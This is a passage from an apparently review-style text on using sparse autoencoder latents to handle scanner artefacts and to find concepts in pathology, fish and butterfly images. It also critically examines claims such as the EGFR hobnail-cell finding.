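The gains are about one percentage point at most. The best result on unfamiliar preparations came from removing 91% of the latents, which is too many to count as a precise removal of scanner artefacts. A comparison with 340 randomly chosen latents would show whether the information about scanners mattered. On thin tissue slices, removing 3,500 latents lowered the result from 60.5% with the original activations to 58.6%. All the images come from one internal dataset, so the experiment tests differences in equipment and preparation but not differences between hospitals.

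The example images suggest why it is difficult to separate information about the scanner from information about the tissue. Many of the latents that best distinguished the scanners responded to the same tissue in both versions of an image. Such a latent can carry both kinds of information, so removing it loses both.

An artefact is easier to deal with when it has its own latents. Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues found five PICASSO latents for tissue folds made during preparation. They trained a tumour classifier on slides in which folds occurred with normal tissue, then tested it on slides in which folds occurred with tumours. The classifier detected 61% of the tumours. Setting the fold latents to zero raised this to 95% without retraining.

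This case was favourable because the researchers had created the bias themselves and knew which artefact to look for. The classifier had learned to associate folds with normal tissue, so removing them pushes its predictions towards "tumour". Anyone using the method in a clinic would need to know how many false alarms it adds.

Of the 5,000 chest X-ray patterns in the *CXR-LanIC* dictionary, 400 concern medical devices and 500 concern artefacts. Devices are real objects visible to radiologists, but they can still mislead a classifier. A chest drain, for instance, shows that a doctor has already found something to treat.

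Another safeguard is to check whether the same concepts appear in images from other sources. *CLEAR-HPV* (2026) reports tissue concepts related to the human papillomavirus that stayed consistent across three collections of tumour slides, and treats this as evidence against artefacts. The consistency is evidence against artefacts peculiar to one collection, but not against those that occur everywhere, such as folded tissue.

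### Looking for concepts that nobody has named

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026; first version 2025) argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are most useful for discovering unknown concepts. They accept that simpler methods often work better when the concept is known in advance. In one study they cite, which covered 113 text classification tasks, classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than those trained on the original activations. The results for bird attributes and cell types are consistent with this. But an SAE can suggest candidate concepts before anyone knows what to label, which a classifier can't do because it needs labels for its target concept.

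They use "unknown concept" to mean one that a researcher could not have specified as the answer to a question, even if the concept itself is familiar. Their examples come mostly from text, such as finding out what makes people click on a headline. They also propose that, once a latent has suggested a concept, researchers label the data for that concept directly and test whether the *labels* predict the outcome. An unreliable latent then does little harm, because it is used only to suggest the concept.

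The check is easy for headlines because a language model can label them, but tissue images would need pathologists. A general vision-language model might repeat the mistake that led to the latent's name, and labelling errors that depend on the image don't average out.

### Fish fins and butterfly wings

A method for discovery should at least find what experts already know. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs do this using photographs of fish. They trained an SAE on DINOv3 activations from 56,300 photographs, then compared its latents with outlines of ten body parts, such as the head and the dorsal fin, in 4,600 others.

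For each part, they took the best-matching latent and calculated its average precision, which is 1 if the latent ranks every patch of that part above all other patches. The mean over the ten parts was 0.54, and seven parts reached at least 0.3. Parts that covered few patches were much harder to find, which is a problem for anyone looking for rare structures.

The butterfly experiment is closer to real research. *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene* are two species whose local forms imitate each other so well that telling them apart takes an expert. Beattie and colleagues trained SAEs on 24,800 images and ranked the latents by how well each separated the two members of a look-alike pair:

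$$\text{selectivity} = 2\left|\frac{U}{n_1 n_2} - 0.5\right|.$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of images of the two forms, and $U/(n_1 n_2)$ is the share of pairs, with one image of each form, in which the image of the first form activates the latent more. If that share is 95%, the selectivity is 0.9. A latent that does not separate the two forms scores 0. The ranking requires only the butterflies' names, not a list of traits.

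A co-author who knows these butterflies examined the five highest-ranked latents for each of three pairs. For every pair, the top latent matched a known distinguishing trait, such as the fringe of the hindwing or the position of a red patch on the forewing. In total, three to five of the five latents for each pair matched such traits. The *melpomene* image that most strongly activated one latent turned out to be a mislabelled *erato*.

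Beattie and colleagues call this rediscovery and leave true discovery to future work. That step would be difficult, because some latents matched no known trait. Such a latent might represent a trait that biologists have overlooked or reflect the way a museum lit its specimens, and either would score well on selectivity. The expert could recognise the successes only because those traits were already known.

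*Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) introduces a similar test for pathology, with seven tasks for which pathologists compiled descriptions of the tissue patterns an explanation should mention. Explanations limited to a few concepts recovered much of the known morphology, while those that spread a decision over many concepts were no better than random ones. If a method fails this kind of test, there is little reason to believe the unfamiliar concepts it proposes.

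### A candidate sign of a lung cancer mutation

PICASSO led to a claimed discovery about lung cancer. Some lung cancers have a mutation in the EGFR gene that determines whether certain drugs are likely to help. Classifiers can predict the mutation from ordinary tissue slides, although pathologists cannot readily see it. Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues found that the two latents with the most influence on such a classifier responded to "hobnail" tumour cells, which bulge into the open space of a gland.

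Among 530 patients, the two latents had correlations of 0.19 and 0.33 with the mutation. They account for about 4% and 11% of the variation, which is far too little for a diagnosis but could still be a useful clue. Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues describe hobnail cells as a previously unrecognised sign of EGFR mutations, but pathologists seem to have linked these cells to the mutations years earlier. If so, the result is a rediscovery like those on the butterfly wings, which would support the method but not the claim of novelty.

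These patients' slides come from the same public collection as PICASSO's training data, and Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues say that the finding needs confirmation in other groups of patients. To apply the check that Peng and colleagues propose, pathologists who don't know the patients' mutations could mark hobnail cells on slides from other hospitals, and researchers could then test whether those marks predict the mutation. They would also have to account for other differences between patients with and without the mutation, such as tumour type or the laboratory that prepared the slides.

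Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues strengthened ten lymphocyte latents in the slides of 76 patients to simulate a treatment that adds immune cells to breast tumours. A survival model then predicted a lower risk. The reported p-value of about $4 \times 10^{-31}$ does not match the reported test statistic, which corresponds to roughly 0.0005 for two groups of 76. Either value would show only that the survival model associates lymphocytes with a better outcome. Patients whose tumours contain many lymphocytes may differ in other ways, so only a clinical trial could show whether adding the cells helps.
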